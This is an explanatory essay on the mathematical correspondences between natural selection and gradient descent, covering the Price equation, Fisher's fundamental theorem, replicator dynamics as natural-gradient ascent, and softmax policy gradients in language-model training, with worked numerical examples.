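# Natural selection and gradient descent: the mathematical correspondences and their limits

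## Selection, gradient descent and the kinds of correspondence between them

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Gradient descent is a method for minimizing a mathematical function by repeatedly changing its inputs a small amount in the direction that lowers the function fastest. Engineers use versions of it to train neural networks, including language models. Both processes advance by many small steps without foresight and can produce complicated structures that nobody designed in detail. Biologists and computer scientists have also found equations that describe both processes, exactly in some cases and approximately in others.

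The two subjects developed separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006), R.A. Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright founded population genetics, the mathematical study of how the genetic makeup of populations changes, in the 1920s and 1930s. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had described gradient descent in 1847, and it developed within numerical mathematics. The biologist Steven Frank notes in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) that Shahshahani worked out a geometry for selection and Amari a similar one for learning algorithms, but that such insights stayed "confined to their domains". Computer scientists borrowed from evolution mostly for problems where they could not compute a gradient, and evolution came to look like the standard example of search without gradients. Grimmer (2026), in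 *Direct From Darwin*, attributes this reputation to the history of the tools. The mathematical theory of continuously varying traits, such as height, has relied on gradients since Fisher.

### One generation of selection

The simplest case is a population that reproduces asexually and contains a few heritable types. A type's frequency is its share of the population. Its fitness is its expected number of offspring, and the population's mean fitness is the average over types, with each type counted in proportion to its frequency. One generation of selection then follows a single rule:

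new frequency = old frequency × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose 90% of the population is type A, with one offspring each on average, and 10% is type B, with 1.2. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02, so type B rises from 10% to 0.12 ÷ 1.02, or about 11.8%. Doubling both fitness values would give the same frequencies because the mean would double too, so population geneticists usually work with relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population mean.

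Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, point out that population size is set outside a model that uses only relative fitness, so the population never shrinks however badly its members do. They also show that reasonable measures of fitness can disagree. An organism that gives birth at rate 0.2 and dies at rate 0.1 has an average of two offspring in its lifetime, and its lineage grows at rate 0.1. If both rates double, it still has an average of two offspring, but its lineage grows twice as fast. The claim that selection increases fitness is therefore incomplete without a specified measure of fitness.

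Richard Lewontin held that selection requires individuals to differ, the differences to affect survival and reproduction, and offspring to resemble their parents in the traits that differ (quoted in Arthur, 2026, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*). Mutation supplies new differences. It is rare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that it typically occurs around once per million gene copies per generation. In the standard models, whether a mutation occurs does not depend on whether it would help.

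Sexual reproduction complicates the multiplication rule because it does not copy a successful genotype whole. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass on one, which recombination has assembled from pieces of both. A parent might have the gene variants (alleles) A1 and B1 on one chromosome and A2 and B2 on the other. If the two genes lie far apart, the parent is as likely to pass on the new combination A1 with B2 as the old combination A1 with B1. If they lie very close together, the parent nearly always passes on an old combination, a tendency called linkage. The multiplication rule still works for the alleles of a single gene, as long as each allele's fitness is averaged over all the genotypes in which it occurs. In finite populations, allele frequencies also change by chance, through genetic drift.

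### One step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some data. For a language model it is high when the model assigns low probability to the word fragment, or token, that actually comes next in a text. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each of which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. A step of gradient descent is then:

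new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. For a network with one parameter θ and the loss (θ − 3)², the loss at θ = 1 is 4 and its slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves θ to 1.4 and reduces the loss to 2.56.

Calculating the gradient over all the training data at every step would take far too much compute, so engineers estimate it on a random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The batches can be large. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) used 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 25 million tokens per step, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used about one million.

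Neither set of experiments used the plain rule above. AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each parameter's step. Muon, a newer one, reshapes the update for a whole matrix of parameters at once. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, and training algorithms differ largely in which preconditioner they use. The learning rate also changes over a run, rising at the start, holding steady for a long stretch and then falling. A proof that selection matches plain SGD would not automatically apply to the way engineers train large models now.

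### What moves

The rule for selection updates a distribution, the full list of types with their frequencies, while the rule for training updates a single point, one setting of all the parameters. Much of the mathematics that connects evolution to learning concerns the mean of a distribution, which is a single point computed from the whole distribution.

Natural selection can act only on differences between individuals. Suppose the finches on two islands have the same mean beak length, 10 mm. On the first island, half have 8 mm beaks and half have 12 mm beaks, while on the second every beak is 10 mm. If long beaks become useful and the 12 mm birds leave 1.5 times as many offspring as the 8 mm birds, then after one generation 60% of the finches on the first island have long beaks and the mean is 10.4 mm. On the second island, beak length doesn't change until a mutation appears. A neural network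 resembles the second island in having only one value for each parameter, but gradient descent can change those values immediately because backpropagation uses calculus to find the slope and doesn't need variants to compare.

Population genetics follows the frequencies of genes and genotypes, while quantitative genetics follows the mean and variance of traits such as height, which depend on many genes. Frank shows that the effect of selection on the mean depends only on how the traits vary together and on the slopes of a regression of fitness on those traits (the best straight-line fit across the population). As the population narrows around its mean, these slopes become ordinary gradients at a point, so a formula about populations can describe a single parameter vector. However, the change in the mean does not determine the change in the variance, and the variance is needed to predict how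 the mean will change in the next generation.

Whether evolution is random depends on what is being described. Fisher pictured a large population on which selection acts almost deterministically, while Wright stressed small groups that wander by chance. Grimmer proves that both descriptions can be correct for the same asexual organisms, with the total population changing predictably while the sub-populations within it drift. Anyone who compares a training run to evolution therefore has to decide whether the network corresponds to the whole population, its average member or one lineage inside it.

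### Uphill and downhill

Biologists speak of climbing fitness and engineers speak of descending a loss, but the difference is only a matter of sign. Going down (θ − 3)² is the same as going up −(θ − 3)², and both Arthur and Frank translate between the fields by negating the function.

Multiplying every type's fitness by the same constant leaves selection unchanged, while gradient descent is unaffected by adding a constant to the loss. Taking the logarithm of fitness reconciles the two by turning multiplication into addition, which is one reason it appears in several of the formulas that link selection to gradients.

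### Four strengths of claim

Writers use words such as "equivalent" and "the same" for relationships of very different strength. The strongest in one sense is an identity, which is true by definition. The main example here is the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to differences in reproduction and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring. Frank obtains it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, so it holds for every population. But the equation alone predicts nothing, because its fitness values come from the change that actually took place.

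Grimmer's theorem goes further, because it derives a conclusion from assumptions that could be false. It assumes asexual reproduction, genotypes that vary continuously and mutations that follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, the large predictable population and the small drifting ones are two descriptions of one process, as long as the drift has a particular size and shape. The mutation rate and the change in each sub-population's variance together determine that size and shape. SGD with exactly this noise added then faithfully simulates an evolving population. Ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the choice of batch, does not automatically meet the condition. Adam, the training algorithm on which AdamW is based, fits only after a change to its momentum term, which carries earlier steps forward.

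In a limit equivalence, two processes differ in general but coincide as some quantity tends to zero. Whitelam and colleagues (2021) mutated a neural network's parameters at random, accepted or rejected each mutation according to its effect on the loss, and showed that for small mutations the procedure approximates gradient descent with random noise. Grimmer objects that their acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, not population genetics. Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) began from a biological model of mutation and reached SGD as a limit, which Grimmer considers more faithful to evolution.

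The function x² at x = 1, where the slope is 2, shows why the limit is needed. A mutant that differs by 0.1 gains 0.21, which gives an estimated slope of 2.1. For a mutant that differs by 0.001, the estimate is 2.001. Curvature affects the estimate more when the mutation is larger, and real mutations need not be small. A limit result also covers only the quantities in its statement, so two processes may agree on the average direction of a step and still differ in their noise or step length.

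An analogy is a claim that two processes resemble each other, without an equation that carries over from one to the other. Arthur proposes a category, "cumulative selection", for any system whose features vary randomly, whose states differ in how long they last, and whose successive states resemble one another. Arthur includes both populations under natural selection and networks trained by SGD. In a network, random batches make the parameters vary, a high loss tends to bring large gradients that soon move the network to a new state, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. Arthur raises the objection that the gradient biases the variation toward improvement, and answers that selective breeding is biased too. This answer seems weak, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but not their mutations, while the gradient determines the change itself. Arthur presents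 the neural network case mainly to stimulate ideas, and it would be a mistake to draw numerical predictions from it.

People also disagree about whether the analogy is good. The AI researcher Quintin Pope calls the evolution of human capabilities a "bad analogy" for AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) observes that the animals in a single generation carry out many billions of steps of learning, nearly all of which is lost when they die, and that selection then shifts the balance of traits slightly. No theorem about selection and gradients can settle this dispute by itself, because the dispute is about which biological process should be compared with training.

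### Gradient of what, and in which space?

A claim that selection follows a gradient should specify which function the gradient belongs to. In training, it is the loss, which engineers define beforehand. In biology, the candidates include the gradient of mean fitness, the gradient of its logarithm, and the slope of an individual's relative fitness on its own traits, and these can point in different directions. Sometimes there is no fixed function. For example, when males are scarce, parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as sons become common.

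Selection and gradient descent may also move through different spaces. In the LessWrong forum post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) remarked that selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of an architecture that engineers have already chosen. On that view, the closer counterpart of gradient descent is learning within a brain. The researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in a reply, but noted that another school of thought gives learning within a lifetime a much smaller role.

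The steepest direction depends on how distance is measured, so selection and gradient descent can move in different directions even when the slopes are the same. Suppose that fitness rises equally steeply with two uncorrelated traits, and that the population's variance is four times as large in one as in the other. Selection then moves the mean of the more variable trait four times as far in a generation, while plain gradient descent would move both by the same amount. The population's path is the steepest one uphill if distance is measured relative to the population's variation, but not if it is measured in raw trait units.

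## The Price equation and Fisher's fundamental theorem

George Price published a first version of the Price equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and expressed surprise that nobody seemed to have noticed such a simple relation before. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is forty years older and concerns the case where the trait is fitness itself. Fisher proved something narrower than the claim that selection always raises a population's mean fitness, although nearly everyone who commented on the theorem for decades read it that way. Under that reading, the theorem would be the most direct link between selection and gradient ascent.

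### Deriving the Price equation

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) starts from a population of several types. Type i has frequency q, fitness w and trait value z, and a bar marks the population mean. After reproduction, the share of the new generation that descends from type i is q′ = q × w ÷ w̄, the multiplication rule for one generation of selection. These descendants have an average trait value z′, which may differ from z, for example because of mutation. The labels refer to ancestors, so a mutant child of a type 2 parent still counts under type 2.

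The change in the average trait, summed over types, is:

Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Adding and subtracting Σ q′z splits this into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The sum on the left contains the changes in frequency, with each type's trait held at its old value. The sum on the right contains the differences between parents and their offspring. Since q′ − q equals q(w/w̄ − 1), the sum on the left is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring. The sum on the right is an average in which successful parents count for more. The result is the Price equation:

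Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) × Δz]

Suppose individuals with trait values 1, 2 and 3 make up 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of a population, and their fitnesses are 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Mean fitness is 1 and the mean trait is 2. If offspring match their parents exactly, the frequencies become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the mean trait rises to 2.1. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between fitness and trait, as the Price equation requires. If the offspring of parents with trait 3 instead average 2.8, the transmission term is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06, and the mean rises only to 2.04.

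The derivation does not require genes. Price gave the example of a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance term gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who pass.

### Putting fitness in place of the trait

The trait z can be anything measurable, including fitness. If offspring have the same fitness as their parents, the transmission term disappears and the covariance of fitness with itself is a variance:

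Δw̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄

In the example, the variance in fitness is 0.02. Selection raises mean fitness by the same amount, to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.02.

Dividing by mean fitness changes the result only when the mean differs from 1. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that the division applies when fitness is the number of offspring per generation. Fisher worked in continuous time and measured fitness as a growth rate, so the instantaneous increase in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness.

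A variance cannot be negative, so under these conditions mean fitness never falls. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and shows that, without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest types in the original population remain. With mutation, mean fitness can fall, because offspring may be less fit than their parents and the transmission term can outweigh the variance.

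The result also depends on keeping one scale for fitness. If fitness is rescaled every generation so that its mean is always 1, the mean never changes. In *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations* (2015), Frank shows that selection still produces a gain in this case, but an equal loss in the other term cancels it.

### Additive genetic variance and the partial change

Because sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes, Fisher's theorem uses only one part of the variance. For example, a gene might have two alleles, B and b, each at frequency 1/2, in a population that mates at random, with b harmful only in individuals that carry two copies.

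| Genotype | Frequency | Fitness | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 1/4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bb | 1/2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| bb | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last column comes from the best-fitting straight line for fitness against the number of B copies, which has a slope of 0.4. Fisher called this slope the average effect of the gene. It is also the average change in fitness from replacing a randomly chosen b in the population with a B. Half of all b copies are in bb individuals, where the replacement adds 0.8 to fitness, and half are in Bb individuals, where it adds nothing.

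The total variance in fitness is 0.12. The variance of the straight-line predictions, 0.08, is the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variation in fitness that can be explained by giving every copy of an allele the same effect. The other 0.04 depends on how the alleles combine.

Selection raises the frequency of B from 0.5 to 0.6, which takes the average number of B copies per individual from 1 to 1.2. If each copy still added 0.4 to fitness on average, mean fitness would rise by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which equals the additive genetic variance. But after the survivors mate at random, mean fitness is 1.072, a gain of only 0.072. The gain is smaller because the bb genotype has fallen from 25% to 16% of the population, so replacing a b with a B helps less often, and the average effect of a B copy has dropped to 0.32.

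Fisher's theorem covers the 0.08 and not the 0.072. It gives the change in mean fitness that results from changes in gene frequencies while the average effects stay at their old values. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the theorem from the product rule of calculus, in the form that applies to changes of any size. If p is an allele's frequency and b its average effect, mean fitness is the sum of b × p over all alleles plus a constant, which the formula treats as one more term with p = 1. The change in mean fitness is then:

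Δw̄ = Σ bΔp + Σ p′Δb

To show that Σ bΔp is a variance, Frank writes each individual's fitness as w = g + ε, where g is the fitness predicted from its alleles and ε is the error. With mean fitness scaled to 1, the change in an allele's frequency, Δp, equals the covariance between fitness and carrying the allele. Multiplying each allele's Δp by its average effect, b, and summing over alleles gives Cov(g, w). A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so Cov(g, w) equals Var(g), the additive genetic variance.

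Everything that alters the average effects goes into Σ p′Δb, which Fisher attributed to the "environment". *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) explains that he used the word broadly enough to include dominance (interaction between the two alleles of one gene) and epistasis (interaction between different genes), as well as the climate and competing species. In the example above, the shortfall of 0.008 would count as an effect of the environment even though selection caused it.

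*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) gives a reason for measuring selection by only the additive part of the change. It considers a population whose genotypes do not differ in fitness and whose members fertilize themselves. Each generation, half of the heterozygotes (individuals with two different alleles) are replaced by equal numbers of the two homozygotes. If heterozygotes are not exactly intermediate in height, average height changes, but selection cannot be responsible because there are no fitness differences. In such cases the additive part of the change is zero, as a measure of selection should be, while the non-additive part is not.

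### Ninety years of interpretation

Fisher stated the theorem in 1930 in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. He wrote that the rate of increase in an organism's fitness is "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time", and compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics. According to Price, Fisher usually omitted the words that would have limited the claim to the increase produced by selection. He also had no symbol for that partial change, so readers had to infer from context which change he meant.

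Sewall Wright cited the theorem in support of his adaptive landscape, on which selection moves a population up a surface of mean fitness at a rate proportional to the slope. Fisher rejected this use of his theorem. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) quotes Fisher's 1941 objection that selection acts on individuals and is not governed by the average condition of the species. In 1958 Fisher added that a function which never decreases exists only in "the special and restricted cases which Wright has chosen to consider".

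Other population geneticists spent about forty years adding conditions to the theorem, such as random mating and the absence of gene interactions, and finding cases in which mean fitness fell. Price's 1972 paper showed that these cases did not contradict the theorem. His strongest evidence was the sentence just before Fisher's statement of the theorem, which refers to the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio". Price also blamed Fisher's presentation, calling his definition of average effect "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of".

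Fisher had also given an equation for the total change, which Price rearranges as:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness measured as a growth rate, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. A species whose growth rate stayed well above zero would overrun the earth, and one whose rate stayed well below zero would die out. M must therefore stay close to zero most of the time, so the losses from deterioration and crowding roughly cancel W. A theorem stating that mean fitness keeps rising at rate W would have contradicted Fisher's own equation.

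Price's explanation spread slowly. The abstract of *Proof of Fischer's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, a 1979 talk at a London symposium, still described Fisher's proof as "not understood". Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, brought Price's reading to wider attention, and A.W.F. Edwards developed it further in 1994. Frank and Montgomery Slatkin restated it in 1992 as a comparison of environments. The selection part is the difference in mean fitness between the new and old populations when both live in the old environment. The remainder is the change in the new population's mean fitness due to the new environment.

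Some papers still use the older reading. *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics* (The Panda's Thumb, 2024) criticizes a 2018 paper by Bill Basener and John Sanford for treating the theorem as a mechanism of perpetual improvement. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) introduces the theorem as describing the total rate of change in mean fitness, though it later acknowledges the partial reading.

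### Whether the theorem is deep or trivial

Price concluded that Fisher's theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had thought. He argued that selection always improves a species for the conditions of an instant earlier, and that because those conditions keep changing, the improvements need not accumulate when measured on a fixed scale. He wanted a theorem about fitness "defined in terms of some fixed standard". Ewens, too, doubted that the partial change had much biological significance. Crow (2002), in *Here's to Fisher, additive genetic variance, and the fundamental theorem*, took nearly the opposite position. He argued that the statement as Fisher wrote it is too inexact to be a theorem but expresses a great deal about evolution in a few words.

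Grafen replies to the critics that Fisher wanted to separate selection from the rest of evolution, and that any measure of selection alone must leave out other causes. He also argues that much of the theorem's value lies in the definition of fitness that comes with it. In a population of mixed ages, it isn't obvious how to weigh survival against fertility. Fisher's definition supplies a weighting for which the theorem holds, and so identifies a quantity that selection improves. This second argument seems stronger, because biologists could not have worked out that weighting from the ordinary meaning of "fitness".

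The Price equation is the subject of a similar dispute. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" in 2011. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank answers that he had used the word "tautology" himself in 1995, and that rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form can still reveal relationships that were hard to see.

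Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, supports Frank's answer by deriving several older results from the Price equation, including Fisher's theorem and the breeder's equation. The breeder's equation predicts the change in a trait by multiplying the effect of selection on the parents by the share of the trait's variance that is additive genetic. Queller ranks the Price equation above the others because it needs the fewest assumptions. But each derivation restricts what the equation is about or adds assumptions, and the results in their usual forms neglect the transmission term. The predictions come from those restrictions and assumptions, so both sides are partly right.

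In his 2026 paper, Frank interprets Fisher's partial change as the amount mean fitness would have changed if gene frequencies had shifted as they did but the average effects had stayed the same. Economists similarly divide a wage gap between two groups into a part reflecting differences in education and a part reflecting differences in what each group earns for the same education. Economists often care most about the second part, which may contain hidden discrimination, whereas Fisher cared about the equivalent of the first. Frank sees no way to settle the disagreement between people who find such divisions misleading and people who find them useful. The algebra is not in dispute, though, and anyone who wants to know whether a population's mean fitness is increasing needs the total change.

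### An ascent result without a gradient

Frank compares Fisher's method to gradient descent, which also works out the effect of changing one thing while holding the others fixed. Both methods can misestimate the effect of a finite step. For the loss x² at x = 1, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.4 if the slope stayed constant, but it lowers it by only 0.36 because the slope flattens along the way. The gap between 0.08 and 0.072 in the genetic example has the same cause. In both cases, the error shrinks faster than the gain as the steps get smaller.

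The comparison fails when the average effects change for other reasons, such as a worsening climate or a fitness that depends on which other organisms are present. The neglected term can then be as large as the gain from selection, however short the time step. Gradient descent on a fixed loss has no such term. Fisher's theorem is therefore a full ascent result only when the neglected term is zero, as it is for asexual types with constant fitnesses and no mutation. In general, it shows only that selection raises mean fitness when gene effects are held at their current values.

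Even in the favorable case, the variance in fitness gives the rate at which mean fitness increases but not the direction in which the mean trait changes, which a gradient would give. If we reverse the fitnesses in the first example, so that traits 1, 2 and 3 have fitnesses 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the variance is still 0.02 and mean fitness still rises to 1.02, but the mean trait falls to 1.9 instead of rising to 2.1.

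Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves that the variance in fitness equals the squared speed at which the population's frequencies change, with distance measured so that a given change counts for more when a type is rare. In discrete form, we divide each type's squared change in frequency by its old frequency and add up the results. For the three traits this gives 0.05² ÷ 0.25 twice, or 0.02 again. Baez writes that variance in fitness may not cause progress, "but it does cause change". His proof allows every type's fitness to depend on the numbers of all the others, and he notes that almost any system of equations for positive quantities changing over time can take this form, including systems in which nothing steadily increases.

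A point that moves along the gradient of a function gains height at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The variance in fitness could correspond to this squared length, but only if there is a function to climb and a way to measure distance. Fisher's theorem supplies neither, and it concerns allele frequencies, not parameters. Finding the direction of change requires an equation for the frequency of each type.

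## Replicator dynamics as gradient ascent on type frequencies

The replicator equation is the continuous-time version of the multiplication rule for one generation of selection. Fitness, f, now means a type's growth rate. If q is the type's frequency and f̄ = Σ qf is the population's mean fitness, the frequency changes at the rate:

dq/dt = q(f − f̄)

A type's frequency is its number divided by the size of the population. The number grows at rate f, the type's fitness, and the population grows at rate f̄, the mean fitness, so the frequency grows at rate f − f̄. Adding the same constant to every fitness does not change this rate. A type with zero frequency stays at zero, so the replicator equation is "non-innovative". Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, contrasts such equations with models in which mutation can introduce new types.

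Unlike Fisher's theorem, the replicator equation gives the direction in which the frequencies move, so we can ask whether that direction is a gradient.

### Steepest ascent and the length of a step

Suppose every type's fitness f is constant. Mean fitness, Σ qf, is then a linear function of the frequencies q, and its slope with respect to each frequency is that type's fitness. A small step changes each frequency by some amount v, and these changes must add to zero because the frequencies always sum to 1. The step raises mean fitness by Σ fv, and the steepest direction is the one with the largest gain for a step of a given length.

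With the ordinary squared length, Σ v², the best step is proportional to f minus the unweighted average of the fitnesses. This step cannot describe selection, because it ignores the types' frequencies and can even increase an absent type.

Shahshahani instead measured the squared length as Σ v²/q, which gives more weight to changes in rare types. Baez's result uses the same measure. To find the steepest direction, we maximize Σ fv while holding Σ v²/q fixed and Σ v at zero. Lagrange's method gives one condition per type, f − λ − μv/q = 0, where λ and μ are constants, so v is proportional to q(f − λ). Since the changes sum to zero, λ must equal the mean fitness, f̄ = Σ qf. The steepest direction is therefore q(f − f̄), the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

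The two measures of length can give quite different directions. In this population, mean fitness is 0.11:

| Type | Frequency | Fitness | Ordinary steepest direction | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −1 | −0.099 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | +0.080 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | +1 | +0.019 |

Ordinary steepest ascent lowers the frequency of A and raises only that of C. Selection also lowers the frequency of A, but most of the increase goes to B, which is less fit than C but nine times as common. Mean fitness rises by 0.34 per unit of Shahshahani's length in the replicator direction and by 0.20 in the ordinary direction. Per unit of ordinary length, the gains are 0.92 and 1.41, respectively.

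Mean fitness rises here at a rate of 0.118, which is the variance in fitness. The squared length of the replicator step, Σ v²/q, is also 0.118. Baez's result is that the variance equals the squared speed of the population. When fitnesses are constant, this squared speed is also the squared length of a gradient.

### The Fisher–Rao metric and the natural gradient

Almost any process that steadily improves something can be written as some kind of gradient ascent. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* reports that, under mild conditions, a system of equations in which some quantity never increases can be written as a matrix multiplied by that quantity's gradient. Shahshahani's result is therefore interesting because of the particular way it measures distance.

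Statisticians had arrived at the same measure because they wanted the distance between two probability distributions to reflect how easily someone could tell them apart from samples. A rise from 1% to 2% is much easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 51%. If there are two types, the squared length is about 0.0101 for the change at 1% and 0.0004 for the one at 50%, so detecting the change at 50% takes roughly 25 times as many samples.

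The statistical measure is the Fisher information metric, or Fisher–Rao metric. For each parameter, it averages the squared slope of the log probability. When the parameters are the frequencies q, the slope of log q is 1/q, and the average is q × (1/q)² = 1/q, which is Shahshahani's weight. Harper adds that, up to a constant factor, this is the only metric that stays the same when the data are reduced to a sufficient statistic, a summary that retains all the information about the distribution.

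Steepest ascent under this metric is called the natural gradient. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, illustrate the idea with a trip from Rome to Chicago. The cities have nearly the same latitude, so the shortest route on a flat grid of latitude and longitude runs almost due west, but the shortest route on the globe starts out north-west. Ordinary gradient descent treats the parameters as a flat grid, so its path changes if we describe the same distributions with different parameters. The natural gradient does not depend on that choice, as *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) emphasizes.

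In optimization terms, the metric supplies a preconditioner. Selection multiplies the vector of fitnesses by a matrix that depends only on the current frequencies, which gives q(f − f̄) for each type.

### When fitness depends on frequency

The replicator equation also applies when a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, but then the frequencies need not follow a gradient. They do if each type's fitness is the partial derivative of some function V of the frequencies with respect to that type's frequency, a condition Harper takes from a textbook by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund. Selection is then steepest ascent of V under Shahshahani's metric, and V rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness.

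The usual example is a game in which individuals meet at random and each pair of types has fixed payoffs. A suitable V exists if the payoffs are symmetric, meaning that when an A meets a B, both receive the same amount. In these shared-interest games, V is half the mean fitness. Adding the same amount to every type's fitness doesn't change the replicator dynamics, so a suitable V still exists. Most conflicts of interest break the symmetry, and in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors the type frequencies can cycle.

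Payoffs between the alleles of a single gene are symmetric because the two alleles paired in an individual share that individual's fitness. In the earlier example, BB and Bb have fitness 1.2, bb has 0.4, and each allele has frequency 1/2. The average fitness of a B allele is 1.2 and that of a b allele is 0.8, so the variance among alleles is 0.04. If we read the fitnesses as growth rates, V rises at a rate of 0.04. Mean fitness is twice V, so it rises at 0.08, which is the additive genetic variance from Fisher's theorem. In continuous time with random mating, the shortfall of 0.008 that appeared over a whole generation disappears.

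### Softmax logits

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, closely parallels selection. The model's possible outputs correspond to types, their probabilities to frequencies, their rewards to fitnesses, and the model's average reward to mean fitness.

A language model, however, computes a score z, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of all of them. The slope of the average reward with respect to a logit is p(r − r̄), where p is the option's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Gradient ascent changes the logit at this rate, whereas the replicator equation uses the same expression for the rate of change of the probability. Softmax converts the logit changes into probability changes, which brings in the probabilities a second time.

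Suppose one option has probability 0.99 and reward 0, while a better one has probability 0.01 and reward 1. Under the replicator equation, the better option's probability grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Under ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, the better option's logit rises at 0.0099 and the other falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 0.0198. The better option's probability grows at 0.01 × 0.99 times that rate, or about 0.0002, which is about 50 times slower than under the replicator equation.

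For two such options, the replicator speed is p(1 − p) and the softmax speed is 2p²(1 − p)². The softmax gradient is half as fast when the options are equally probable, but about 5,000 times slower when p is 0.0001. A larger learning rate doesn't remove this disparity, because it multiplies the softmax speed by the same factor at every probability. Raising p from 1% to 99% takes about 9 units of time under the replicator equation and 108 under the softmax gradient.

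The natural gradient cancels the extra factor, so each logit changes at a rate equal to its reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) turned this into NeuRD, an algorithm for neural networks. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, a practical benefit of NeuRD is that its updates are not weighted by the option's current probability.

This benefit comes with higher variance when the algorithm has to estimate its updates from samples, as *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows. An option with a probability of 1% appears in about one sample in a hundred, so to be right on average, its update must be a hundred times as large when it does appear. The softmax gradient multiplies the update by the option's probability p, which cancels this correction, but in NeuRD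 the correction remains.

### Ratios among equally fit types

In an infinite population, the replicator equation implies that the logarithm of the ratio between two types' frequencies changes at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness. If two types are equally fit, their ratio stays constant, however much they both gain from less fit types.

Under the softmax gradient, when two options have the same above-average reward, the logit of the more probable one rises faster, so the ratio of its probability to the other's grows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, and also show that the difference between the two options' values of e^(−z), where z is the logit, stays constant.

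Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has 0.7. The correct answers each have a reward of 1, and the wrong answer has a reward of 0. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the correct answers stays at 2 to 1, and they end up with two thirds and one third of the probability. Under the softmax gradient, the ratio grows to about 5 to 1 by the time the model is 90% correct, and to about 14 to 1 at 99%.

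Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less probable answer eventually disappears, but it does. The logits' rates of change sum to zero, so as the wrong answer's logit falls without limit, at least one correct answer's logit must rise without limit. Because the difference in e^(−z) between any two correct answers stays constant, only the leading answer's logit can do this, unless several are tied for the lead.

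### Evidence from the training of language models

These results matter for language models because a problem often has several correct solutions, and developers would like a model to keep using more than one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes the better answers more likely.

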